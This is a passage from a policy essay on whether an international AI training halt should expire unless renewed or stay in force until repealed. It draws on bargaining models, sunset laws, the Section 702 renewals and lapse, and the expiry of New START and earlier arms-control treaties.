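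With a default of zero, the responder will accept almost anything, so the proposer funds the public good at the level it alone prefers and keeps the rest. In an example with a budget of 100 points, one party's ideal spending on the public good is 40 points and the other's is 25. The efficient level, which counts the benefit to both, is 65. Under the discretionary rule, the parties spend 40 or 25, depending on who proposes.

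Under the mandatory rule, the responder can fall back on last year's spending, so the proposer can't cut it without offering something in return. A proposer who may not propose next year also has a reason to set spending higher now, as insurance. If there is a 60 percent chance that the same party proposes again next year, and both parties value next year at 80 percent of this one, the formulas in Bowen and colleagues' 2012 draft give long-run spending of almost exactly 65.

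The party that cares more about the public good always gains from the mandatory rule. The other party also gains if both are patient, power changes hands often and they value the public good similarly. In the extreme case where the proposer changes every year and the parties' values are close, the other party gains if it values next year more than about 71 percent as much as this year. If their values differ greatly, the party that cares more may at first push spending above the efficient level, and the other party then offers payments to bring spending down.

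Duffy and Kim (2023), in *Public Good Bargaining under Mandatory and Discretionary Rules*, tested the model on students at the University of California, Irvine, using these same numbers. Pairs divided 100 points over a series of rounds, with a one-in-five chance after each round that the series would end. As the model predicts, proposers put significantly more into the public good under the mandatory rule. They fell slightly short of the efficient level because they gave responders more points than they needed to under the model. Under the discretionary rule, they were also more generous than the model predicts. Diplomats bargaining over AI may be less fair to each other than students dividing points, but the default had the expected effect even among people who didn't use all their power.

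In an AI council, the public good would be the safety that a halt provides to everyone. If halts expire by default, a chair who cares little about that safety could threaten to let the halt lapse unless the other members accept a weaker cap. Under a standing halt, the last agreed cap would stay in place if they refused.

The two models reach different conclusions because different things change between votes. In Bowen and colleagues' model, the parties' values stay the same and only the proposer changes, so a carried-over default protects members against a bad proposer. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, circumstances change, and the same default stops members from responding to them. An AI council would face both kinds of change, because its chair would rotate while evidence on safety came in.

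*Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) models temporary and permanent spending changes together. In the model, neither kind alone typically gives an efficient result over time. Spending swings depending on who proposes it if all changes are temporary, and either swings in the same way or gets stuck if all are permanent. Combining measures of different lengths gives an efficient result, as long as the parties know how their needs will change.

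Suppose members agree that a halt needs restrictions of strength 8 in the first term, 5 in the second and 2 in the third. They could adopt a permanent measure of strength 2, another of strength 3 that lasts two terms, and a third of strength 3 that lasts one. Restrictions would then fall from 8 to 5 to 2 without another vote. In the model, no later proposer can do better for itself without making the other party worse off, so the plan stays in place.

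But council members don't know how dangerous AI will be in ten years. When needs change unpredictably, Bowen and colleagues recommend rules that depend on circumstances. In the United States, for example, unemployment benefits can last longer when unemployment is high. An AI halt has no indicator as good as the unemployment rate, and Finke found that conditions for lifting a halt would be hard to verify. Layered measures are probably still worth having for the parts of a halt that members can predict, such as how long they need to set up inspections.

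### What members do between votes

Between votes, members decide whether to obey the halt and how much to invest in adapting to it, and both decisions depend on how long they expect it to last. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) describes how states that deal with each other repeatedly can enforce an agreement by threatening retaliation. Two countries may leave each other's spy satellites alone, for example, because each would answer an attack in kind. The threat works only if both expect the relationship to last long enough.

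Suppose a government would gain 3 units from one secret training run, but if it is caught, the halt collapses and it loses 1 unit for each year the halt would have continued. With four years left, it would lose 4 units, so it has reason to comply. With two years left and no prospect of renewal, it would lose only 2, so it has reason to cheat. A 90 percent chance of another five-year term adds 4.5 units to the expected loss, which makes complying the better choice again. Members may therefore start cheating, or openly building up for the end of the halt, as soon as they expect a renewal to fail.

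Research on climate treaties has found a less obvious problem with short terms. *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (Harstad 2016) models countries that pollute and also invest in green technology. A country that has invested a lot can cut emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to cut more at the next negotiation. A University of Oslo article gives the example of Denmark, which had invested heavily in wind power when the European Union was negotiating emission cuts. Poland, which had little renewable energy, argued that cutting would be easier for Denmark.

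Countries that expect this invest less, especially when the next round is close. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because one side has already paid for something that the other can exploit. Harstad found that short-term agreements on emissions can leave every country worse off than no agreement would. An agreement should be tougher and last longer if intellectual property rights are weak, since countries then have less reason to develop technology that others can copy.

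Something similar could happen under an AI halt. A government might help its companies move their chips to permitted work, or pay for the inspection equipment that a strict cap needs. At the next renewal, other members could say that this government can easily accept an even lower cap. If it expects that, it will prepare less, and members will come to each renewal less ready than they could have been. The parallel with climate is only partial, because a country with many wind turbines loses little if a climate treaty ends, while a country that has converted its data centres may fall behind rivals that kept theirs ready for training. Governments therefore have a further reason to prepare less when a lapse seems likely.

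Longer terms avoid much of this, but governments have to be willing to join. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012) shows how the hold-up problem can encourage them to. If a treaty could specify everything, including investment, there would be no hold-up problem, but most countries would prefer to stay out and benefit from the others' efforts. If it can't specify investment, only a large group finds a long agreement worthwhile, so a country that stays out may leave the others signing only short agreements, with all their problems. This makes joining more attractive, and under some conditions the result is as good as any agreement could achieve.

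The result depends on how quickly an investment pays off. In a model that Eichner co-wrote, countries underinvest only in green technologies that take a long time to pay off, and only in the last period of an agreement. If technologies that pay off quickly are cheap enough, the hold-up problem and the incentive to join a large group hardly matter. For AI, moving chips to other work is probably quick, while building an inspection system that other governments trust is slow. A short-term halt might therefore do the most harm to inspections, which members need to detect cheating.

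Offering a longer halt only if more governments join could still be useful. A council might agree that the halt runs for two years if five governments sign and ten years if 12 do. A government deciding whether to join would know that its signature could make the halt last longer. This is more likely to attract governments that want a long halt, but those that lead in AI may prefer a short one.

### Learning before committing

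Short terms may also help governments reach agreement. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, argued in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001) that governments often sign a treaty without knowing how its benefits will divide among them. A limited term lets them learn this by living under the treaty and then renegotiate, which is more useful the more uncertain they are at the start. Koremenos's main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years. A withdrawal clause may offer similar reassurance. According to Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, many environmental agreements struggle to attract and keep members, and earlier research suggests that a well-designed withdrawal clause may help.

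An AI halt seems to fit this argument well, since few treaties would begin with so much uncertainty. During the first term, members would learn what they give up under the halt, whether inspectors can find hidden chips, and how quickly better algorithms weaken the cap. Safety researchers could also keep working on existing models.

Members would learn much less about the danger itself, because a halt that works prevents anyone from training the systems they disagree about. Similarly, in Koremenos's model, a short term is worth less when members can't separate the treaty's effects from other effects. If five years pass without a disaster, one government can say that the halt prevented it and another that there was never any danger, and neither can prove it. A renewal vote every two years would add little new evidence about the danger, but it would carry the same risk of a lapse and give members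 another chance to demand concessions for their votes.

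## What happens when laws expire unless renewed

Legislatures have put expiry dates in laws for centuries, so they have often held the kind of renewal vote that an expiring AI halt would need. Before a law expires, an agency or committee may review how it has worked. The legislature then votes on a bill to reauthorise it, often with changes. If negotiators run out of time, the legislature can extend the law by a few days or months while they keep negotiating, but if nothing passes, the law lapses.

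In the US Congress, a renewal must pass the House, usually win 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and get the president's signature. Repealing a permanent law takes the same steps. The two kinds of law differ only in what happens if Congress does nothing, as Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), but that difference matters a great deal because passing anything is so hard.

British ministers can renew some laws by order, and the procedure used determines what happens if Parliament doesn't vote. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve the order. Under the negative procedure, the order becomes law unless one House objects, as University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018) explains. A law renewed this way continues past its expiry date if Parliament does nothing.

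### The case for an expiry date

The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in the 1780s, arguing that Congress would have to reconsider the army regularly, "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents", and that each vote would give the opposition a chance to warn the public. Later, in the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry wanted a tax law to have an expiry date because otherwise the president or a single house could block its repeal, in effect a reverse veto.

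Gersen recounts both arguments and adds one about learning. When legislators first act on a new risk, they know little about it and may be badly frightened. A law that expires makes them reconsider once they know more and are calmer. For example, all the early American riot acts except Connecticut's were temporary, and the legislatures let them expire after one to three years. Gersen therefore favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, which would seem to include AI. But fear can fade while the danger stays the same, and a council that votes in a calm year may have learned nothing more about the danger.

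An expiry date also makes a law easier to pass, because its opponents have less to lose. Suppose a restriction costs a company 1 unit a year, and the company weights each year's cost at 90 percent of the previous year's. A permanent restriction costs it 10 units and a three-year restriction only 2.71, so it should spend much less on fighting the three-year version. But if it expects an 80 percent chance of renewal every three years, the cost rises to 6.5, which removes more than half of the saving. Sponsors who want weaker opposition must therefore persuade opponents that the law really may end.

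Gersen points out that opponents of a short-term law also have little reason to seek repeal halfway through, since blocking renewal later takes less effort. A three-year halt might therefore face little opposition for two years and then a very hard fight over renewal in the third.

### Sunset reviews in the American states

The largest deliberate trial of sunset clauses began in Colorado in 1976. Its law ended state agencies and boards automatically unless the legislature recreated them, which was intended to make legislators check whether each one was useful. By 1981, 36 states had adopted sunset laws, according to Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*. The states had ended 271 bodies by 1982 but only 54 more by January 1989, for a total of 325, or about nine per adopting state. The first round of reviews seems to have removed the bodies that nobody would defend,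 leaving fewer for later rounds to remove.

By then, twelve states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, mostly states whose part-time legislators had too few staff to do the reviews. Florida had ended 90 agencies and created 104. South Carolina's auditors did 117 reviews over 20 years and recommended ending 15 programmes or agencies. The legislature ended two minor ones, and the Center for Effective Government describes the effect on state funding as negligible.

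The share of reviews that end in abolition varies a lot. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose 2015) counted 505 recent reviews in 11 states, of which 104 ended a board or law. Ohio, which reviews many small committees, accounts for 79 of the 104. In the other ten states, about 11 percent of reviews ended a board or law. More often, the legislature renewed the body with changes or merged it with another. Maryland, for instance, closed the board that licensed electrologists, who remove hair permanently, and moved its work to a committee of the nursing board.

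Supporters' best example of savings is Texas. A Nevada study cited by Baugus and Bose estimated that Texas saved about $784 million over 27 years and spent $29 million on reviews. In *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the Texas Sunset Commission now claims savings of $1.1 billion since 1977, from 603 reviews that abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright. The commission is not a neutral judge of its own work, and both savings figures depend on estimates of what the state would otherwise have spent. A doctoral study of state budgets, also cited by Baugus and Bose, found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than other states, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

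The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study that used about 60 years of data and linked sunset laws to a 27 percent rise in output per person within ten years. Reviewing licensing boards is very unlikely to have caused so large a rise. The summary reports that the average effect shrinks meaningfully when the study leaves out poorly matched states, and that some groups of states show no gain or a loss. The more modest finding that the gains come early and taper off after about five years fits the pattern of abolitions.

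All this is weak evidence about how often a halt would survive. Professions often support the boards that license them because licences keep out competitors, so a board facing expiry usually has the backing of the industry it regulates. The AI industry would oppose a halt on training.

### How thorough the reviews are

A review under threat of expiry can take substantial work. Texas reviews an agency about every 12 years. According to the Texas Comptroller, the agency first evaluates itself, and then a permanent staff conducts interviews, field visits, surveys and analysis to decide what should change and whether the agency is needed. Baugus and Bose estimate that a state review takes from several hundred to several thousand hours of work.

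Britain's Parliament has debated renewals of anti-terrorism powers much less thoroughly. When the House of Lords debated in 2003 whether to keep the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, four members spoke, including the minister proposing renewal. Thirteen MPs attended the first Commons debate on renewing control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016) describes the renewal of the powers that replaced control orders. A committee considered the new powers for 32 minutes. Opposition members appeared not to know that the government had published figures on the powers' use an hour and a half earlier. One MP complained of hearing nothing about how well the powers had worked. The full House of Commons then approved another five years without debate.

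Even so, the votes let critics register dissent. By convention the Lords don't reject such orders, but in 2009 members forced a vote on disapproving the control order renewal and lost by 135 to 48. A year later they lost by only 57 to 49.

Australia gave its domestic intelligence agency special questioning and detention powers with a three-year limit. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) recounts that a parliamentary committee recommended a next term of no more than five years, but Parliament chose ten. This put off the next compulsory review for a decade.

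Scholars who have studied how sunset clauses affect lawmaking more generally are sceptical of their benefits. Kysar (2011) argues that the clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found a wide gap between theory and practice in Israel, where temporary laws grew from 3.5 percent of all legislation in the first parliament to 15.4 percent in the nineteenth. Part of the explanation may be that temporary laws sometimes serve to get past disagreements within the government, as Bar-Siman-Tov is quoted as saying in *The political turmoil*, an investigation by the Israeli news site Shomrim. Most of the temporary laws in the Israeli study did expire, contrary to the common belief that such laws last for ever.

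Texas and Westminster both use expiry dates, so the difference between them probably arises because Texas pays people to do the review and gives them time. An expiry date on its own obliges members to vote, which they can do in 32 minutes. If drafters of an AI halt want the vote to be based on evidence, they would need to require inspectors with access to the data centres to publish a report some months beforehand. They could require the same report under a standing halt.

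### Routine renewal

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and then renewed it three times.

| House vote | For and against | Term |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 (first passage) | 293–129 | about four and a half years |
| September 2012 | 301–118 | five years |
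| January 2018 | 256–164 | about six years |
| April 2024 | 273–147 | two years |
| 29 April 2026 | 235–191 | three years, not passed by the Senate |
| 30 April 2026 | 261–111 | 45 days |
| 11 June 2026 | 198–218 | three weeks, failed |

The two-year term ran out on 20 April 2026. Republican leaders tried to pass a five-year renewal, then the 18-month one President Trump had demanded, and both failed. Many of the objectors wanted better privacy protection for Americans, whose messages the agencies also pick up. Congress settled for an extension to 30 April, which the House passed overnight and the Senate approved by voice vote (Michigan Public, 2026). A three-year bill then passed the House with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against, according to Michigan Public's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026), but it got no further. Hours before the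 new deadline, Congress passed the 45-day extension instead (Michigan Public, 2026).

Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June 2026, for the first time since its enactment, after Congress failed to extend it. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that a procedural vote in the Senate failed on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats. Six days later the House rejected a three-week extension under a fast procedure that needed a two-thirds majority. The extension didn't get even a simple majority, according to American Courant (2026). ModernAction's *Congress has not renewed a major surveillance law after Section 702 lapsed* (2026) still listed the law as unrenewed on 18 July.

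Surveillance continued after the statute expired because a special court approves the programme a year at a time, and it had already approved collection until March 2027. *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, explains that this approval outlives the statute. Companies can't use the lapse to refuse orders either. According to the Brennan Center, Yahoo refused to comply in 2008, during a gap between the predecessor law and Section 702, and the court ordered it to obey. All this made missing the deadline less serious for legislators, which is perhaps why they missed it.

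An AI halt may be harder to renew than Section 702 was before 2026, because the lobbying would be different. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, Michigan Public reported. Agencies that use a power every day will fight to keep it, and most people under surveillance don't know they are being watched. Under a safety restriction, the regulated companies know what each month of delay costs them, so they have a reason to oppose renewal. The people it protects are scattered, and many of them have never heard of it.

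Congress renews some restrictions easily. Since 1988 US law has forbidden guns that metal detectors can't find, and Congress has extended that ban several times, including by voice vote in 2013. Hardly any manufacturer wanted to sell such guns. Congress also imposed a temporary moratorium on state taxes on internet access in 1998, kept extending it, and made it permanent in 2016. The moratorium restricted state governments and benefited the industry. An AI halt would restrict the industry itself, so it may be harder to renew than either of these laws.

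### Lapse without a decision to repeal

The federal ban on assault weapons faced both a repeal vote and an expiry date. In May 1994 the House voted 216–214 to ban the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons, and the ban became law that September with a ten-year limit that its sponsors had accepted. In March 1996, after elections had changed the majority, the House voted 239–173 to repeal it. The Senate never took up the repeal, so the ban stayed in force.

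In March 2004 the Senate voted 52–47 to extend the federal assault weapons ban for ten years, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against it, and the Senate rejected it 90–8. The House held no vote on renewal, and the ban ended on 13 September 2004. When a House majority had earlier opposed the ban, it survived because continuation was the default. In 2004 expiry was the default, so the ban ended even though a Senate majority supported it.

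When the US federal assault weapons ban expired in 2004, manufacturers could resume sales at once. If Congress had restored the ban a year later, the weapons sold in the meantime would still have been in private hands. Similarly, models trained after an AI halt lapsed would remain if the halt were restored, and unlike with weapons, people could copy them.

The federal security programme for chemical plants had far more support and ended anyway. It required more than 3,000 American sites that held dangerous chemicals to adopt security plans, which federal inspectors checked. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend it. The Senate was about to leave for its summer break, so supporters asked for unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul objected, and the programme lapsed on 28 July. Inspectors lost their authority to enter the plants, and the government could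 no longer require plants to submit workers' names for checks against its terrorist watch list. Two years later Congress still hadn't restored the programme.

Paul could block only the quick route. Senate leaders could have spent several days of debate on the bill, but other business mattered more to them. If the rule had stood until repealed, the same shortage of time would have kept the inspections going. Some plants presumably kept their fences and guards after the lapse. *After the sunset* (Fagan, 2013) examines how temporary laws can go on affecting behaviour after they expire. But a company is more likely to keep a fence it has already paid for than to leave expensive chips idle once a halt expires.

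The third case is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with one another and the government. Its renewal was part of a temporary spending bill, which got 55 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate on 30 September 2025. The main dispute over the bill was about health insurance subsidies. The law lapsed that night along with the government's funding. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, in a bill that passed the Senate 60–40 and the House 222–209.

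The six-week gap did limited harm there because companies could postpone sharing or take legal advice. During a gap that long in an AI halt, a company could begin a training run without breaking any rule. When the council restored the halt, it would have to decide whether the company must abandon the run, and the company's government would have a vote on that decision.

### Expiry used as leverage

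In these lapses, supporters ran out of time or votes. In Texas in 2017, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state Senate, deliberately used an expiry deadline to press for other laws. The Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, was due to expire, along with four smaller boards for psychologists, counsellors and related professions. Practically nobody wanted to abolish them. But Patrick wanted a law on which public bathrooms transgender people could use, as well as limits on local property taxes, and the House was resisting. The bill to keep the boards had not passed when the regular session ended in May.

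Governor Greg Abbott then had to call a special session for July to extend the boards, and he put 19 other subjects on the agenda. The Senate passed a bathroom bill 21–10, but the House never voted on it. The legislature did extend the boards. Patrick had won another month of debate but no bathroom law, and the standoff had left Texans unsure for some months whether anyone would keep licensing their doctors.

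Congress bargained over Section 702 in the same way, with mixed results. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the programme, secured a promise to declassify a secret court opinion about it within 15 days. That concession concerned surveillance and gave legislators information for the next vote. The June demands had less to do with surveillance. Talks collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026). Democrats refused any extension while Pulte was in line for the job, and Trump tied renewal to an election bill, as ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* described.

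Patrick's threat was partly a bluff, because a state without a medical board would have embarrassed the Senate as much as the House. A government whose companies want to resume training would not be bluffing if it threatened to let a halt expire, because it would be content to see the restriction go. Other governments might also struggle to tell whether it wanted the halt to end or supported the halt and was holding out for better terms.

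### When the executive keeps a lapsed law going

American export controls limit foreign sales of goods with military uses. For years they rested on the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress repeatedly allowed to expire. On 17 August 2001, three days before the act was due to expire again, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency and kept the controls in force under a separate law on emergency economic powers. The Senate voted 85–14 for a new statute that September, but the House never passed one. Presidents renewed the emergency every year until August 2018, when Congress put export controls into a defence bill that passed the House 359–54 and the Senate 87–10. The 2018 law has no expiry date, and the Commerce Department now uses it to restrict exports of advanced AI chips.

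For 17 years, then, expiry was the formal default, but in practice the president decided whether the controls continued. They survived a long deadlock, although the emergency law was a weaker basis for them and at first carried lower fines. Legislators who had wanted an expiry date to keep control of the policy lost much of that control.

The government couldn't continue the chemical plant inspections this way, because no other law let it require them. An international halt would be in a similar position, since no world executive could declare an emergency and keep the halt in force. Individual governments could do this for their own restrictions, and a treaty's lapse wouldn't cancel limits that members had already put into their own laws. If the United States and China had both passed such laws, training might stay limited for a while after a failed renewal. But neither would keep its limits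 for long if it thought the other was about to drop them. Drafters relying on domestic laws would want to know which members' restrictions stand on their own and which apply only while the treaty does.

### Expiry dates in AI law

The clearest example in a federal AI bill is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy that "shall terminate" seven years after enactment "unless renewed by Congress". The programme would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

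The bill addresses the weakness of the British reviews. Within 360 days, the secretary of energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results, and update it at least once a year. By the renewal vote, Congress should have several years of evidence from actual systems, because the bill lets developers keep training while the government tests what they build. A full halt would produce much less of that evidence.

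It is less clear what would happen to the deployment ban after seven years. The expiry clause ends the programme, but the ban is in a different section and has no end date. It forbids deployment by anyone who does not take part in the programme. Once the programme ends, a developer will argue that the ban has no effect because there is nothing left to join. Read literally, though, the text could mean that nobody may deploy a new system, because nobody can comply any longer. A court would probably prefer the developer's reading, since Congress is unlikely to have meant an expired testing scheme to become a total ban. But a bill with such large fines should include one more sentence to settle its default, rather than leave it to a judge.

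The bill also contains a standing rule, the definition of the systems it covers. The secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. The figure of 10^26 operations would therefore remain until both chambers acted, even as better algorithms made it a poorer guide to what a model can do.

Another federal proposal would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In May 2025 the House voted 215–214 for a budget bill containing the ban, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The end date was meant to make the ban acceptable, but even a shortened version didn't win over the senators, many of whom thought five or ten years was practically permanent in AI development.

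Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, makes the opposite complaint about state legislatures, that many of their AI laws and bills lack sunset clauses and gather too little data on whether they work. One example is a set of proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders help, and users may learn to ignore them. Frazier wants expiry dates together with data collection, and the British experience supports combining the two.

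Utah had already put an expiry date on its 2024 law on disclosing the use of generative AI. The law was due to end after a year, but in 2025 the legislature extended it to July 2027. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has no expiry date. A state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and the law stays in force if legislators ignore the advice.

Frazier's argument is strongest for rules like the hourly reminder. If that rule lapses by accident, some people will go a few months without a notice they may not have been reading, and the legislature can restore it at its next session. But if a ban on deploying a dangerous system lapses, the legislature may be unable to undo what companies release in the meantime. A state could reasonably set an expiry date for the reminder rule, keep the deployment ban in force until the legislature votes to end it, and require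 the same data on both.

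## Arms control treaties with an end date

A legislature can pass a lapsed law again if it finds the votes, but a government that wants a lapsed treaty back needs the agreement of the other parties, some of which may be glad that it ended. Arms control treaties resemble an AI halt more closely than domestic laws do, because they limit something that governments think gives them power. Some treaties between Washington and Moscow ended on a fixed date, while others had no end date but allowed either side to leave.

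### How New START ran out of extensions

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could deploy 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could own 800 launchers, including those out of use. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the limit on all launchers kept either side from building up spares that it could load quickly. The two countries also exchanged data and made 18 inspections a year.

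New START entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the United States and Russia could extend it once, by up to five years. In late 2020 President Trump offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused. Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021, 16 days before the treaty was due to end, and quickly agreed with President Putin to extend it for the full five years. If Trump had won the 2020 election, the treaty might well have ended in 2021. Drafters of an AI halt could at least avoid setting a renewal date just after an election in a leading member state, when a new government has barely started work.

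New START allowed only one extension, which was used in 2021, so there was no later renewal to vote on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* and Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) both make this point. So did Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, who began his defence of the lapse with "Even if we could have legally extended the treaty" (quoted in Schneider's *No Extension of the New START Treaty*, 2026). The governments could have amended the treaty to allow another extension, but an amendment needed the same approval as a new treaty, which in the United States means a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

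An expiring AI halt with a limited number of renewals could end the same way, even if all 15 members of a council wanted to keep it. The limit is useful because governments that fear a permanent halt are more likely to believe that a temporary one will end if the text says so. But drafters would have to be confident in advance that nobody will need the halt after the last renewal.

New START had lost most of its verification long before it expired. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never restarted. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that France and Britain join any future talks. Russia stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces. That March, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reported that it had also stopped sharing notices of missile tests.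 The United States then withheld its own data. It also offered to discuss a successor without preconditions (Madhani, 2023, *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*), but no such talks were under way when the treaty ended.

Russia seems to have kept roughly to the limits anyway, during three years in which neither side could inspect the other. The State Department concluded that Russia engaged in no large-scale activity above them in 2024, though it was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have gone slightly over.

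On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's central limits for one year after the treaty ended, without verification. Trump called this a "good idea", but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that the Russian foreign ministry was still waiting for a formal reply on 4 February 2026. The treaty expired at midnight GMT at the start of 5 February. Trump wrote that day that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty.

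American officials wanted different terms because New START didn't cover Chinese weapons or Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. China has about 620 warheads and is building more, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). An end date is meant to let governments respond to changes like this. But the old limits ended before anyone had negotiated new ones, and China has refused to join such negotiations because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

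### Ten months without a treaty

On the day New START expired, Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping to its limits informally for six months. Lewis and Stein called this a handshake deal with no verification and no agreed definitions, so either side could do more or less what it wanted. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions. American officials did not, and later denied that any informal agreement existed (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Both accounts could be partly true. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that neither president had approved the idea, so negotiators may have settled on something that Trump never adopted.

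A six-month deal would have expired in early August. In August, Kommersant reported that Washington had declined Moscow's proposal to keep the limits and wanted a better agreement that included China. Russia's pledge doesn't depend on a deal. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament in February that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

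DeCamp found no sign by late September that either side had deployed extra warheads or launchers. The published estimates can't show much about this, because they date from around the time the treaty expired. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads in February, and *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia had 1,796 in March. Both figures are above the treaty's limit of 1,550 mainly because they include weapons stored at bomber bases, while the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. The American figure also includes about 100 bombs in Europe that the treaty never covered. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia appears to be below the limits, even though they estimate that its missiles alone carry about 1,600 warheads. Outsiders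 can't resolve a difference that small without inspections.

The U.S. Congress set aside $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the Navy had closed to comply with New START. But in October, Howard (2026) still counted 20 working tubes on each submarine, out of the original 24, in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*. Extra warheads inside tubes already in use would be much harder to see, and Lewis expects the public wouldn't know about them.

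Negotiations have not begun. Peskov complained in September that they should have started "yesterday". On 11 November the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia, expressed regret that nobody had taken up the Russian offer, according to *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Eight days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable, and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they proposed no steps towards limits. But Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates, which may be a small opening.

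The limits have probably held so far in part because breaking them is slow and brings little advantage. A country can load weapons onto bombers within days, but adding warheads to its submarines takes months and adding them to its land-based missiles can take years. Each side already has enough warheads to destroy the other and expects the other to match any increase. Both had also planned their new missiles and submarines around the treaty's limits.

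An AI company could resume training as soon as a halt lapsed, and might expect to gain a big lead by doing so. Drafters could build in some delay by copying New START's cap on spare launchers. For example, they might require companies to commit most of their large clusters to permitted work, or to keep some of their chips disconnected and under seal, so that resuming took months. Members would then have some time after a failed vote to negotiate before training resumed.

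### Two earlier expiries

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers on land and on submarines for five years while the two countries negotiated a lasting treaty. The agreement expired on 3 October 1977, before the new treaty was ready. In the preceding weeks, the United States had declared that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed similar restraint, and the Soviet Union had made a matching statement.

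The two governments signed the successor, SALT II, in 1979, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan and the Senate never approved the treaty. Even so, both sides kept broadly to its main limits until 1986, when President Reagan abandoned them and the United States exceeded one of the ceilings. Informal restraint lasted about nine years after SALT I expired. It helped that SALT I had never relied on inspections. Each side counted the other's launchers by satellite, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, still obliged them not to interfere with each other's satellites.

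START I, which entered into force in December 1994, had a 15-year term. Unlike New START, it allowed repeated five-year extensions, but neither government wanted one. They were already negotiating a replacement, and in July 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed on ranges for its limits. On 4 December 2009, the day before START I expired, the two presidents promised to keep working together in its spirit.

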